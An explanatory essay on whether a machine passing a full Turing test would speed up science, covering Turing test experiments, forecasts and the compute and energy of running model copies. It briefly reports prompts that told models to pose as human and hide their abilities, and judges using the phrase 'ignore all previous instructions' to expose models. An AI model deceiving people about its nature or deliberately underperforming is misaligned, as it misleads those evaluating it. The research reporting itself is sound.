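# Would a machine that passes a full Turing test speed up science, and how much energy would it need?

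## The claim and the terms needed to follow it

A Turing test is a text conversation in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human. The machine passes if judges cannot do so reliably. A full Turing test is a much harder version that lasts for hours, with informed judges who are trying to expose the machine. There is no single agreed set of rules for it.

A machine that got through such a test would have held its own with experts on whatever they chose to raise, and much of what researchers do all day is also reading, reasoning and writing. Software has the further property that anyone who holds the file can copy it. Some people therefore expect that a machine able to pass would soon turn into a very large supply of cheap research labour, and that science would speed up greatly as a result. Others doubt one part or another of this, and the argument is easier to judge in pieces:

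1. A machine passes a full Turing test.
2. A machine that can do that can also do research labour, meaning the thinking, planning, coding, calculating and writing that researchers do, as distinct from equipment, materials and waiting time.
3. People can copy the machine cheaply and quickly, so that one artificial researcher becomes many.
4. More research labour makes science go faster.

Any one of these steps can fail on its own. A machine might fool every judge but never have a worthwhile research idea. It might be an excellent researcher but need a warehouse of chips for each copy. Or millions of copies might run but all have to wait for the same cell cultures to grow. Electricity limits the number of copies that can run at once, because each one draws power and the available power stations can supply only so much.

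If each of the four steps has a 70 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has about a 24 per cent chance (0.7⁴). The probability that AI speeds up science could be higher, because a machine could be a capable researcher and still fail the Turing test.

### Turing's game and his two forecasts

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing thought the question of whether machines can think was too meaningless to discuss, and he replaced it with a game. In the original form, an interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Most later versions set a machine against a human, with each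 claiming to be the human.

Typing hides skin and voice, which Turing thought irrelevant, but lets the interrogator ask about "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". Turing's sample questions ask for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. The interrogator may not demand a practical demonstration. This rule matters a good deal for the step from conversation to research, because the interrogator can ask a machine how it would purify a protein, and can catch a muddled answer, but cannot have it do the work in a lab. The test can also be unfair to the machine. A man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and Turing accepted that a machine might likewise play the game badly because it thinks well but in a very unhuman way.

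Turing predicted that in about fifty years, around 2000, programmers would be able to make a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (some 125 megabytes) play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questioning. The machine would therefore have to fool the interrogator at least three times in ten, whereas an interrogator guessing at random would be wrong five times in ten. Turing offered these figures as a guess about progress, though later testers have often treated them as a pass mark.

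Turing was far more cautious about a harder test, which he discussed on BBC radio in *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952). He expected it to be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with "no questions barred", as the mathematician Max Newman put it. That means 2052 at the earliest. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, who has studied the scripts, describes the exchange in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. The common belief that Turing expected machines to pass his test by the end of the twentieth century confuses this forecast with his forecast for the easier test.

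Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, argues that there is no single Turing test, only various Turing-like tests with different judges and rules. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation, in which an ordinary person chats with little reason for suspicion, and aggressive probing, in which an expert looks for the machine's weak points. Only aggressive probing is of much use to an argument about science. Turing likened the game, with the human rival left out, to an oral examination that tests whether a candidate understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". A full Turing test with scientists as judges would be close to a long doctoral viva. Even that comparison makes the argument look slightly stronger than it is, because a university awards the doctorate for the thesis, which takes years, as well as for the viva.

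*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) probably offers the best link between conversation and labour. It describes the test as fundamentally a measure of "substitutability", meaning whether a system can stand in for a real person without the other party noticing. Machines that can do so could take over work that people now do by talking and writing. But much depends on which person the machine stands in for, since even a perfect substitute for an average adult would be replacing someone who cannot do research.

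### Training, inference and the units of computing

The systems at issue today are language models. A language model is a network of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. Training sets these weights. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, the network makes mistakes on examples, and an algorithm adjusts the connections so that it does better. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The result of training is a file of weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on a one-terabyte disk.

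Inference is using the trained model to produce output. The model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, so a 6,000-word scientific paper comes to about 8,000 tokens. The model picks a suitable next token based on the text so far, adds it, and repeats. Recent models that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "reasoning systems" write out intermediate steps before they answer, which improves their results on hard problems but uses more computing. If such a system writes 9,700 tokens of intermediate steps and then a 300-token answer, its owner pays for 10,000 tokens.

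A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. FLOP measure the amount of work in a computation, and FLOP per second measure a chip's speed. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many AI companies use, peaks at about 989 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers and twice that on less precise 8-bit numbers, according to the reference table in *Hardware Assumptions and Units*. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that training Grok 4, a model from the company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One H100 working at its 16-bit peak would need about 16,000 years to do that training. A hundred thousand of them would need about two months, and longer in practice because chips seldom work at their peak.

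Producing a single token takes far less computation. A common rule of thumb is that a model does two FLOP per weight for each token, which comes to 810 billion FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B.

Data centres use chips of many makes, so Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts them into H100-equivalents to add them up. It divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

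The H100-equivalent is a somewhat misleading unit for inference because peak FLOP per second doesn't measure how fast a chip can fetch weights from its memory, and writing text one token at a time depends heavily on that speed. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, and it delivers up to 1.9 times the output on a Llama model with 70 billion weights, according to Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article from a venture capital firm. Yet each chip counts as one H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index also compares memory and the links between chips, so it should reflect inference performance better.

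### Copying a model and running it

Copying an 810-gigabyte file over a 10-gigabit-per-second link takes about eleven minutes and costs almost nothing, and nobody has to repeat the training. Each new human scientist has to go through the whole education again. Turing described the principle behind this copying in 1950. Digital computers are universal, so one machine with a suitable program and adequate storage can do the work of any other, "considerations of speed apart", and the money is spent on speed and storage.

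A model runs well only if its weights are in the chips' own fast memory, and an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of it. Wing estimates that Llama 3.1 405B needs about 1,053 gigabytes, including overhead, while a server with eight H100s has 640. The owner must either compress the weights or split them across more chips, such as sixteen H100s in two servers. AI chips of this class cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Copying the weights file is free, but running the second copy alongside the first takes another sixteen chips.

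Sharing hardware makes it economical to run many copies of a model. A copy, in the sense that matters for research labour, is one running session, and many sessions can use the same loaded weights. An H100 reads its memory at about 3.35 terabytes per second, so sixteen of them need roughly 15 milliseconds to read all 810 gigabytes of weights, which they must do for every new token. A session running alone is therefore limited to about 66 tokens a second, enough to write the 8,000-token paper in two minutes. But the chips can do the arithmetic for many sessions during each pass through the weights. At peak speed and 810 billion FLOP a token, the sixteen chips could in principle write more than 19,000 tokens a second across all sessions, nearly 300 times as many.

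Real services fall somewhere between those two figures. Each session must also keep its conversation in memory, and after loading the weights, the sixteen chips have at most 470 gigabytes left for all the conversations at once. Adding a copy takes few extra resources while chips already running the model have room, but it requires another pair of servers once they are full. Whether copies will be cheap therefore depends on how many chips exist and how many sessions each can carry.

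### Watts and watt-hours

A watt is a rate of energy use, and a watt-hour is the energy used in one hour at a rate of one watt. A server that draws 1,000 watts for a day uses 24,000 watt-hours, or 24 kilowatt-hours. The number of watts each artificial researcher draws determines how many can work at once from a given number of power stations. The electricity bill for a finished piece of work depends on the total watt-hours used, however long the work took.

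The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives January 2026 estimates that the world's AI chips amounted to more than 15 million H100-equivalents and needed over 10 gigawatts (10 billion watts), or roughly 670 watts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the sixteen-chip machine draws about 11 kilowatts. A session running alone on the machine accounts for all of that power, while each of a hundred sessions sharing it accounts for about 110 watts, or 2.6 kilowatt-hours over a full day. An estimate of the energy an artificial researcher needs can therefore vary by a factor of a hundred for the same model, depending on how many sessions share the machine.

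### Which case bears on which step

Eight cases supply the evidence. The Turing tests run so far, together with the stricter rules of a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, bear on whether a machine can pass. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work a human can, bear on when, though each forecaster defines AGI differently. Records of AI systems doing AI research at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, help show whether such a machine could do research labour. Epoch AI's counts of how many copies could run on existing chips test the copying step. A 2023 estimate of the power plants that an AGI workforce would need, and measurements of the electricity that AI agents and data centres use today, address how energy limits copying. A model of many researchers working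 at once bears on whether more labour would speed up science, as does the contrast between mathematics, which is nearly all thinking, and laboratory biology, where much of the job is waiting for experiments.

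## The Turing tests run so far, and the stricter test of the Kurzweil–Kapor bet

Language models have already passed short Turing tests judged by members of the public, in the sense that the judges did no better than guessing. A careful experiment in New Zealand got the opposite result with an older model. Nobody seems to have run a test as long as the one Kurzweil and Kapor bet on.

### Five and fifteen minutes with members of the public

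The best-known results come from Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), the journal version of their 2025 paper. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was the human. The median conversation was eight messages long.

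Because the judge must pick one of the two, a machine that nobody can tell from a person should win half its games. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent, so judges chose it nearly three times as often as they chose the real human. Llama 3.1 405B won 56 per cent. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, won 21 per cent, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules, won 23 per cent. The test included ELIZA to check that judges could spot a weak machine.

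GPT-4.5 and Llama got these results with a persona prompt to act as a young introvert who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen chose this prompt after trying five in an exploratory study. With only a brief instruction to convince the judge they were human, plus background such as recent news, GPT-4.5 won 36 per cent of its games and Llama 38 per cent. GPT-4o had no persona in this experiment, so its 21 per cent is a poor guide to what it could do. In an earlier experiment, where each judge talked to a single witness, judges thought GPT-4o with a persona was human 77 per cent of the time.

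Five minutes is very little time to split between two witnesses, so the journal version includes a 15-minute test, with 205 people from Prolific and 396 games. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, and won 59 per cent of its games. Llama won 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent. Among Prolific judges alone, Llama's win rate fell from 65 per cent in the five-minute games to 56 per cent in the longer ones. Its overall five-minute figure was also 56 per cent, but that mixes two groups of judges. The drop could easily be due to chance in samples of this size, though the extra time may have helped the judges a little.

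### Two tests without a time limit

Turing set no time limit for the game itself, and he meant the man–woman game to be the standard for judging the machine game. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, ran both games 37 times each at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Contestants and judges sat in separate rooms, practised beforehand with a dummy chatbot, and each played only once. The judges could take as long as they liked. They gave their verdicts by labelling two laptops "COMPUTER" and "HUMAN" with sticky notes.

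Thirty-six of the 37 judges correctly identified the model, GPT-4-Turbo, taking 14 minutes on average. In the man–woman game, which took 24 minutes on average, the men misled 21 of the 37 judges.

These numbers also give a pass mark of the kind Turing had in mind. A machine would need to mislead about 57 per cent of judges, slightly more than the 50 per cent other testers use. GPT-4.5 would pass comfortably with 73 per cent and GPT-5 would narrowly pass with 59 per cent, but rates from such different groups of judges may not be comparable.

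Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do badly in Finnish, because models have much less Finnish than English to learn from and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. They tested ChatGPT 5.2 in May 2026 with 36 people, in games that lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. The judge sent each question to both another participant and the model, and saw their answers side by side. After at least three questions, the judge gave a final verdict. Seventeen judges (47 per cent) were right, 16 (44 per cent) were wrong and three (8 per cent) were undecided. The model met the preregistered standard for passing.

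The games tested the model less thoroughly than their length suggests, because each judge was also answering somebody else's questions on the same screen and asked only about five questions on average. The sample was also small, at thirty-six games, so a rough 95 per cent confidence interval still includes the possibility that judges are right about twice as often as they are wrong. The judges clearly found it hard to spot the model, but a larger test might show that they can do it better than chance.

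### Why the results differ

| Test | Model and instructions | Time | Judges correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5, slangy persona | 5 minutes | 27% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5, brief instruction | 5 minutes | 64% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4o, brief instruction | 5 minutes | 79% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-5, slangy persona | 15 minutes | 41% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, student using formal language | No limit, 14 minutes on average | 97% |
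| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2, persona that the model wrote | No limit, 30 to 100 minutes | 47% |

Most of the gap probably comes from the model and its instructions. GPT-4-Turbo belongs to the same family as GPT-4o, which undergraduates in San Diego identified as a machine 83 per cent of the time when it had no persona, not so far from 97 per cent. The prompt in New Zealand told GPT-4-Turbo to pose as a Canterbury student and make grammatical mistakes, but also to write formally and in no more than two sentences. That style is nearly the opposite of the slangy persona's, and writing style was the most common kind of reason that Jones and Bergen's judges gave for their verdicts. In the Finnish experiment, the software also told the model to match the length of the human's answer, which may have helped the machine.

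Temtsin and colleagues suggest that their result may hold for other language models, because progress has become incremental. The later results with GPT-5 and ChatGPT 5.2 make that doubtful, but a proper check would require running a newer model through the Canterbury procedure.

They also suspect that short time limits explain why other experimenters saw models pass. The evidence for this is thin. In their own data, game length did not predict whether the judge was right, but judges made only one mistake in 37 computer games, so an effect would have been hard to detect. Jones and Bergen found that judges did better against Llama when the five-minute games ran longer, yet in the 15-minute games the number of messages made no difference. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) had people pick out the human conversation from online discussions among several users, and found no overall effect of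 length. With threads of 16 posts, participants did about as well as chance, perhaps because they lost concentration. None of these studies shows whether a model could keep an invented life story consistent for many hours.

Results depend heavily on the judges. In the Finnish games, judges cited colloquial language as a sign of a human 23 times. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times, because the colloquial answer usually came from the model. They did better when they looked for known weaknesses of language models. In San Diego's tests, the most accurate judges typed nonsense or tried phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", though few people did this and those who did may simply have been better judges. Shared background may also help, since the undergraduates, who could ask each other about campus life, caught the models more often than the Prolific judges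 did.

The critic Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, objects that fooling many ordinary people doesn't mean a machine could fool a trained judge. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Inverse Turing Bench*. They had software judge 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute games. The human judges had been right 55 per cent of the time on these pairs, while Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78 per cent of the time and GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, 89 per cent. The transcripts therefore contained clues that most people missed. The comparison somewhat favours the software, since the newer models may have seen output from the older ones in training, and Claude did much worse against the persona (59 per cent). But it suggests that a machine might pass with the public and fail with informed judges on the same conversation.

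It is unclear who counts as an informed judge. Jones and Bergen's participants who often used chatbots, or who said they knew a lot about language models, were not consistently more accurate at telling people from machines. The New Zealand experiment deliberately excluded computer scientists and philosophers because Turing had said in 1952 that the interrogator should not be an expert on machines. A full Turing test, however, needs judges who have practised identifying machines.

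### The rules of the bet

In 2002 Kapor predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil bet that one would. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and goes to a charity of the winner's choice. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out the rules, which fix many details that Turing left open:

1. A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each sit on it or send someone, and these two members choose the third.
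2. The committee picks three judges and three human foils, the people who compete against the computer. The judges must not know the foils personally or by reputation.
3. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates by text message for two hours. That makes eight hours for each judge and 24 hours of interviews in all.
4. The computer and the foils all try to come across as human. They may invent their life histories.
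5. Each judge then decides, for each candidate, whether it is a human or a machine. The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
6. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must be equal to or higher than the median rank of at least two of the three foils.

The computer has to meet both conditions. Suppose one judge identifies it as the computer and ranks it 1, while the other two believe it is human and rank it 3 and 4. Its median rank is 3, so it passes if at least two of the foils have medians of 3 or lower.

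These steps make up one trial. A session has at least three trials, so it includes at least 72 hours of interviews. The rules do not include a method for combining the results of the trials.

The first condition is fairly lenient. A judge who guesses at random which candidate is the computer will be wrong three times in four, so a perfect imitator would convince two or more judges in about 84 per cent of trials. The ranking condition is harder to meet, since even a perfect imitator would match or beat two of the foils only somewhat more than half the time. A machine could therefore fail a single trial through bad luck.

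The main difficulty for a machine is the length of the interviews. A judge in the bet interviews one candidate at a time for two hours, whereas the 15-minute games allowed about seven and a half minutes for each witness. In two hours a judge can return to something the candidate wrote much earlier, teach it an unfamiliar game and see how it plays, or work through a problem with many steps. However, the rules do not require the judges or the human candidates to have any expertise. The committee could appoint three laypeople to interview a computer and three shop assistants, and a computer that passed would still win Kurzweil the bet.

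No test published by December 2026 appears to have given judges two hours with each candidate. The Finnish games came closest in length, but each judge dealt with two witnesses and also answered questions. The Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition that ran from 1991 to 2019, used sessions of five to 25 minutes, according to Temtsin and colleagues. Jones and Bergen mention tests of an hour or several hours as future work.

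Kurzweil expected many doubtful claims of success before the real one. In 2014 the organisers of a test announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed. Kurzweil tried it, found it lacking and posted the transcript. A boy writing in a foreign language has a good excuse for not knowing things, which helps a weak machine pass and makes the result nearly useless as evidence of ability.

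### From passing the test to doing research

A machine that passes a Turing test has matched particular people on the questions the judges asked. Those people need not be researchers, however long the test is. Someone who has never read a scientific paper could do well as a human foil in any of the tests above.

The judges in these tests rarely asked about research. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, 61 per cent of judges' interrogations included small talk and 50 per cent touched on opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Only 12 per cent tested knowledge or reasoning. An earlier paper, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, concluded that style and social or emotional factors mattered more than intelligence as people usually understand it. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models won by making mistakes as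 a human would, and that the test is increasingly a measure of "humanlikeness".

ZDNet Korea's *튜링테스트는 통과했지만…AI가 사람처럼 생각할 필요가 있을까* describes an essay in *Nature* that cites GPT-4.5's 73 per cent as evidence that AI already has human-level intelligence. The essay doesn't treat the result as evidence of scientific ability, though. It puts "Turing-test level", which covers school exams, adequate conversation and simple reasoning, at the lowest of three levels. The second, expert level covers doctoral exam problems and difficult programming, and the highest covers revolutionary scientific discoveries.

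Suppose instead that the foils are practising protein chemists and the judges work in the same field. A judge gives each candidate an unpublished result that makes no sense, and asks what might have gone wrong, what experiment to do next and what each possible outcome would mean. The judge can then raise objections or add new facts. A machine could not get far on slang or deliberate spelling mistakes, and it could not have learnt the answer from a paper, because the result is unpublished. If the judges could not pick out the machine after several hours and many such problems, it would have to be doing much of the thinking that chemists do.

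For the Kurzweil–Kapor test to work in this way, the committee would have to change the rules and make every candidate answer as a chemist. The current rules let candidates invent their histories, so the computer could claim to be a retired bus driver and have an excuse for knowing no chemistry.

Talking well about an activity is also different from doing it. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier Turing test among rock climbers, in which a language model knew climbing slang and facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. A biologist judging a test might likewise identify a model by asking what it is like to work at the bench. But the judge can't tell from text alone whether a machine could stick with a project for a year, or notice that an instrument had drifted out of calibration. The judge also questions the human scientist for only two hours, so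 a tie is evidence about the kind of thinking people can do in that time.

A more basic objection is that competence and skill at imitation can each exist without the other. GPT-4.5's win rate doubled from 36 to 73 per cent when it received the persona, but its weights were the same in both cases, and the slang would not have made it a better scientist. Some prompts have told the machine to hide its abilities. Temtsin and colleagues quote one from the earlier single-witness experiment that says "You're pretty bad at math", and the Finnish prompt told ChatGPT not to try to appear intelligent.

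Conversely, judges may catch a machine because it is too good. In the San Diego tests, verdicts that a witness was human because it lacked knowledge were among the most accurate. One judge chose correctly because the human did not know something that "any AI should know". ELIZA, which follows a handful of rules, was judged human about as often as GPT-4o without a persona, though GPT-4o is far more capable at almost any intellectual task. A model that can discuss every branch of chemistry without a pause would be very useful in a laboratory, but judges would recognize it as a machine almost at once. Failing a Turing test is therefore weak evidence that a machine lacks research ability.

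I think the objection is much less damaging to the test with scientists, at least when the machine passes. A machine posing as a member of the public can hide its weaknesses by claiming ignorance, but one posing as a chemist can't claim ignorance of chemistry. A capable machine can easily pretend to know less than it does, while a weak one would struggle to fake specialist reasoning for hours in front of specialists. None of the experiments above set out to use working scientists as foils, so the passes recorded so far are almost no evidence for or against the second step of the argument, from conversation to research labour.

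## Forecasts of when such a system will arrive

The tests run so far give little indication of when a machine might be able to pass as human for hours with expert judges, but several groups of forecasters have estimated a date for this or for AGI. In late October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, was that the first general AI system would arrive in November 2030. To count, the system would have to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, among other things. Other forecasts range from 2027 to some time after 2070.

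### A forecast built from the test itself

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, turned the Turing test into a calculation. Epoch AI, where they worked, calls the method the Direct Approach. A judge receives a text one token at a time and must decide whether a human or a language model wrote it. An ideal judge knows exactly how likely each is to write any given token. If the model is twice as likely as a human to write the next token, the judge's odds that the model is the author double. Taking natural logarithms of the odds allows the evidence from each token to be added, in units called nats. Doubling the odds adds ln 2, or about 0.7 nats.

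Most tokens carry far less evidence than that, and some of them point the wrong way. The judge's running total wanders up and down but drifts towards the truth, and the average drift per token is the model's divergence from human text (statisticians call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence). For a judge who starts at even odds, this gives a simple rule:

expected tokens before detection ≈ ln(required odds) ÷ divergence per token

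A judge who wants odds of 20 to 1 before giving a verdict needs ln 20, or about 3 nats, of evidence. If the model diverges from human text by 0.01 nats per token, detection takes about 300 tokens, or a few short paragraphs. At 0.005 nats per token, it takes about 600. Barnett and Besiroglu's full formula also allows for the judge sometimes reaching the wrong verdict, which lowers the 300 tokens to about 270. They use confidence levels of 90 and 99 per cent, which require 2.2 and 4.6 nats.

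The divergence is useful for forecasting because developers already measure something close to it. Training a language model reduces its loss, which is its average surprise at the next token of human text. Some of that surprise would remain however good the model became, because people are not fully predictable. The rest is the divergence. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind fitted a formula, known as the Chinchilla scaling law, for how the loss falls as a model gets bigger and trains on more text:

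loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, E is the part of the loss that no increase in N or D can remove, and A and B are constants. If developers increase N and D in the best proportion, a hundred times as much computing roughly halves the divergence. Halving the divergence doubles the time a model can go undetected, as Liu also points out in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*. To go undetected ten times as long, a model would need about three million times as much computing.

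### A scientific paper as the test

The formula gives a date only once somebody decides how much text the machine must produce without being distinguishable from a human. Barnett and Besiroglu suggest the length of a scientific paper. They argue that if an expert can't tell a model's papers from those of human scientists over that length, the model can probably do the reasoning that goes into one. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* uses about 5,600 tokens as the length of a typical paper. Epoch's staff were much less sure what length would be enough, and gave an 80 per cent range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens.

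Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a human judge learns from the text in the same way as an ideal judge but more slowly, by a constant "slowdown factor". The median guess for this factor at Epoch AI was 53, meaning a person would need 53 times as many tokens as an ideal judge to reach the same confidence.

With these numbers, a judge who wants odds of 20 to 1 needs enough text for the total divergence to reach 53 × 3, or about 160, nats. Over 5,600 tokens, that allows the model a divergence of about 0.028 nats per token. The Chinchilla law then implies a training run of very roughly 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Fooling an ideal judge with the same paper would require something like 10⁴¹ FLOP.

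The forecast therefore depends heavily on the slowdown factor, which nobody has measured properly. Epoch AI's staff put its 15th percentile at about 10 and its 85th at 290, a range over which the computing requirement changes by a factor of more than three billion. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to narrow this range, in which volunteers uncover a text word by word and signal when they are 90 per cent sure who wrote it. Liu roughly estimated the factor at 5 to 14, using an online game of two-minute chats. If that is right, human judges are better than Epoch AI's staff guessed, and a machine would need tens of thousands of times more computing to fool them.

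Barnett's central estimate, in the blog post *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, was 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP using 2022 algorithms. He thought the method would most likely prove useless for forecasting transformative AI, though he hoped it would be a better foundation than the alternatives. One reader put the two ends of his range into a separate model of AI progress and got dates from 2029 to 2044, or from 2027 to 2033 after doubling the assumed returns to software research.

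Epoch AI's interactive model combines the requirement with trends in spending, chip prices and algorithms to forecast when transformative AI will arrive. Transformative AI here means AI that would bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution if people deployed it widely. The default settings give a median of 2029, with a 10 per cent chance by 2025 and a 90 per cent chance by 2084. Epoch AI presents this as an extrapolation of trends, not its overall view.

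The median forecast was 2036 when Epoch AI released the model in May 2023, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. Over the following months, Epoch AI raised its estimates of how fast spending was growing and algorithms were improving. It also lowered its estimate of the computing required, because the method tends to overstate it. Those changes probably account for most of the seven-year shift from 2036 to 2029. Epoch AI last revised the calculation in January 2024, so the 2029 figure does not reflect later developments.

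### What the method assumes about judges and imitation

Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, liked the approach but found the slowdown factor irritating. He pointed out that judges who knew they were slow could correct for it, and that real judges probably also make errors, taking evidence for a human as evidence for a machine. Turing test results support the point about errors. A slow judge who reads the evidence correctly should still be right at least half the time, but most judges took the slangy GPT-4.5 for the human. More text would not necessarily help such judges and might make them more confident in the wrong answer.

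Sempere also worried about rare giveaways. Suppose a model writes exactly like a human except for one absurd mistake every 10,000 tokens on average, and each mistake gives the judge 10 nats of evidence. Its divergence is 0.001 nats per token, so the simple rule predicts detection after 3,000 tokens. But the judge learns almost nothing until the first mistake, which appears after 10,000 tokens on average. Sempere didn't expect this to affect the forecast much, but it would matter to anyone relying on the machine, since a laboratory could read several sound papers before reaching an absurd one.

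The formula also assumes a judge who only reads. A judge in a full Turing test can ask about whatever the machine seems weakest on, and so should get more evidence from each token. A machine can more easily go undetected for 5,600 tokens when the judge only reads than when an expert questions it. The method also assumes that the statistics of language stay the same throughout a text, although, as Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge, a word can depend on something written arbitrarily far back. Such connections are common in long arguments.

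The argument that a machine able to imitate scientists could also do research rests on the principle that "indistinguishability implies competence". If a model's papers were worse than a scientist's, a good enough judge could use the flaws to identify them. But a machine can be competent without being indistinguishable from a person, as when a program plays superb Go in a style that no one would mistake for a human's. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore describe their figure as an upper bound on the computing required. Sempere thought they should have made it more obvious that the figure is an upper bound and that it depends on the scaling law continuing to hold.

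Readers of Barnett's post also found weaknesses in the principle. One objected that important papers go beyond earlier ones, so a model that imitates existing papers perfectly might only rehash what scientists already know. Barnett replied that he wanted to measure how reliably a model can think over a long text, and that language models already wrote poems that were not in their training data. The reply is only partly convincing, because a new poem doesn't have to be true. Another reader pointed out that most science requires observing the world. Barnett agreed, writing that "science requires a lot more than thinking well". A model could write a flawless-looking paper about an experiment that nobody had done, and a judge who saw only the text might not be able to tell.

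The Direct Approach is at best a forecast of when machines will reason as well as scientists over the length of a paper. It assumes that developers will keep training models mainly to imitate text. The scaling law it uses does not cover training that rewards a model for getting the right answer, whether or not a human would have written it that way.

### The Metaculus questions

Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) is the forecast closest to the full Turing test. The judges and human contestants must all try to stop the machine from passing, but the pass mark is low. At least half of the judges must rate the machine as more human than at least 20 per cent of the human contestants. With five human contestants, a judge could rank four of them above the machine and still count in its favour.

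In August 2025 the median Metaculus forecast for when a machine would pass a full Turing test was March 2029, and the middle half of the forecast ran from August 2026 to September 2033. By October 2025 the median had moved to May 2029. These figures imply a chance between 50 and 75 per cent that a machine passes before 2030. Yet the site's forecasters put the chance that an AI passes the Kurzweil–Kapor test before 2030 at 85 per cent. Perhaps they expected laypeople to judge that test, which its rules allow, or the two questions may have attracted different forecasters.

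Far more people have answered Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Besides passing the two-hour test, the system must average at least 90 per cent across exams in many academic subjects and score at least 90 per cent on a set of programming problems at the first attempt. According to Longterm Wiki, it must also be able to assemble a model car, such as a 1:8 scale Ferrari, or do something equivalent. A machine that could do every intellectual task in science would not count unless it could also control a robot well enough to do this.

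| When people made the forecast | Median date | Middle half of the forecast | Years from forecast to median |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 | 5.1 |
| August 2025 | July 2032 | November 2027 to December 2041 | 6.9 |
| June 2026 | February 2033 | March 2029 to June 2041 | 6.6 |
| October 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | 4.0 |

The Metaculus median moved later during 2025 and had reached April 2033 by February 2026, according to a copy of the question kept by Longterm Wiki. It then moved more than two years earlier between June and October 2026. About 1,900 people had made forecasts by both dates, so most of the change probably came from people revising their forecasts rather than from new forecasters. Metaculus's medians don't come with reasons, and a figure that can shift by two years in four months is a poor basis for precise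 planning.

Metaculus has a similar question on the first "weakly general" AI system, which must do an easier set of tasks and needs no robot. The median forecast moved from June 2028 to September 2027 over the same four months. The lower quartile of the October forecast was 23 September 2026, so a quarter of the combined probability was on dates that had already passed. Some forecasters had presumably not updated their answers, or thought an existing system already met the criteria.

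### How much of the spread comes from definitions

Comparing the two questions on general AI gives a rough idea of how much the definition matters, because the same website collected both forecasts on the same day from similar numbers of people. The medians were a little over three years apart in October 2026, down from nearly five in June. The harder list of tasks, which includes one for a robot, therefore adds several years to the forecast.

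Differences between versions of the Turing test could matter nearly as much. Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters, defined AGI as a system that can pass an adversarial test against a human in the top 5 per cent who has access to experts on various topics. At least half of the judges would have to rate the machine as more human than at least a third of the human contestants. This is much closer to a test with working scientists than the other definitions are, because a human who can consult a chemist can answer questions about chemistry, and the machine would have to match those answers.

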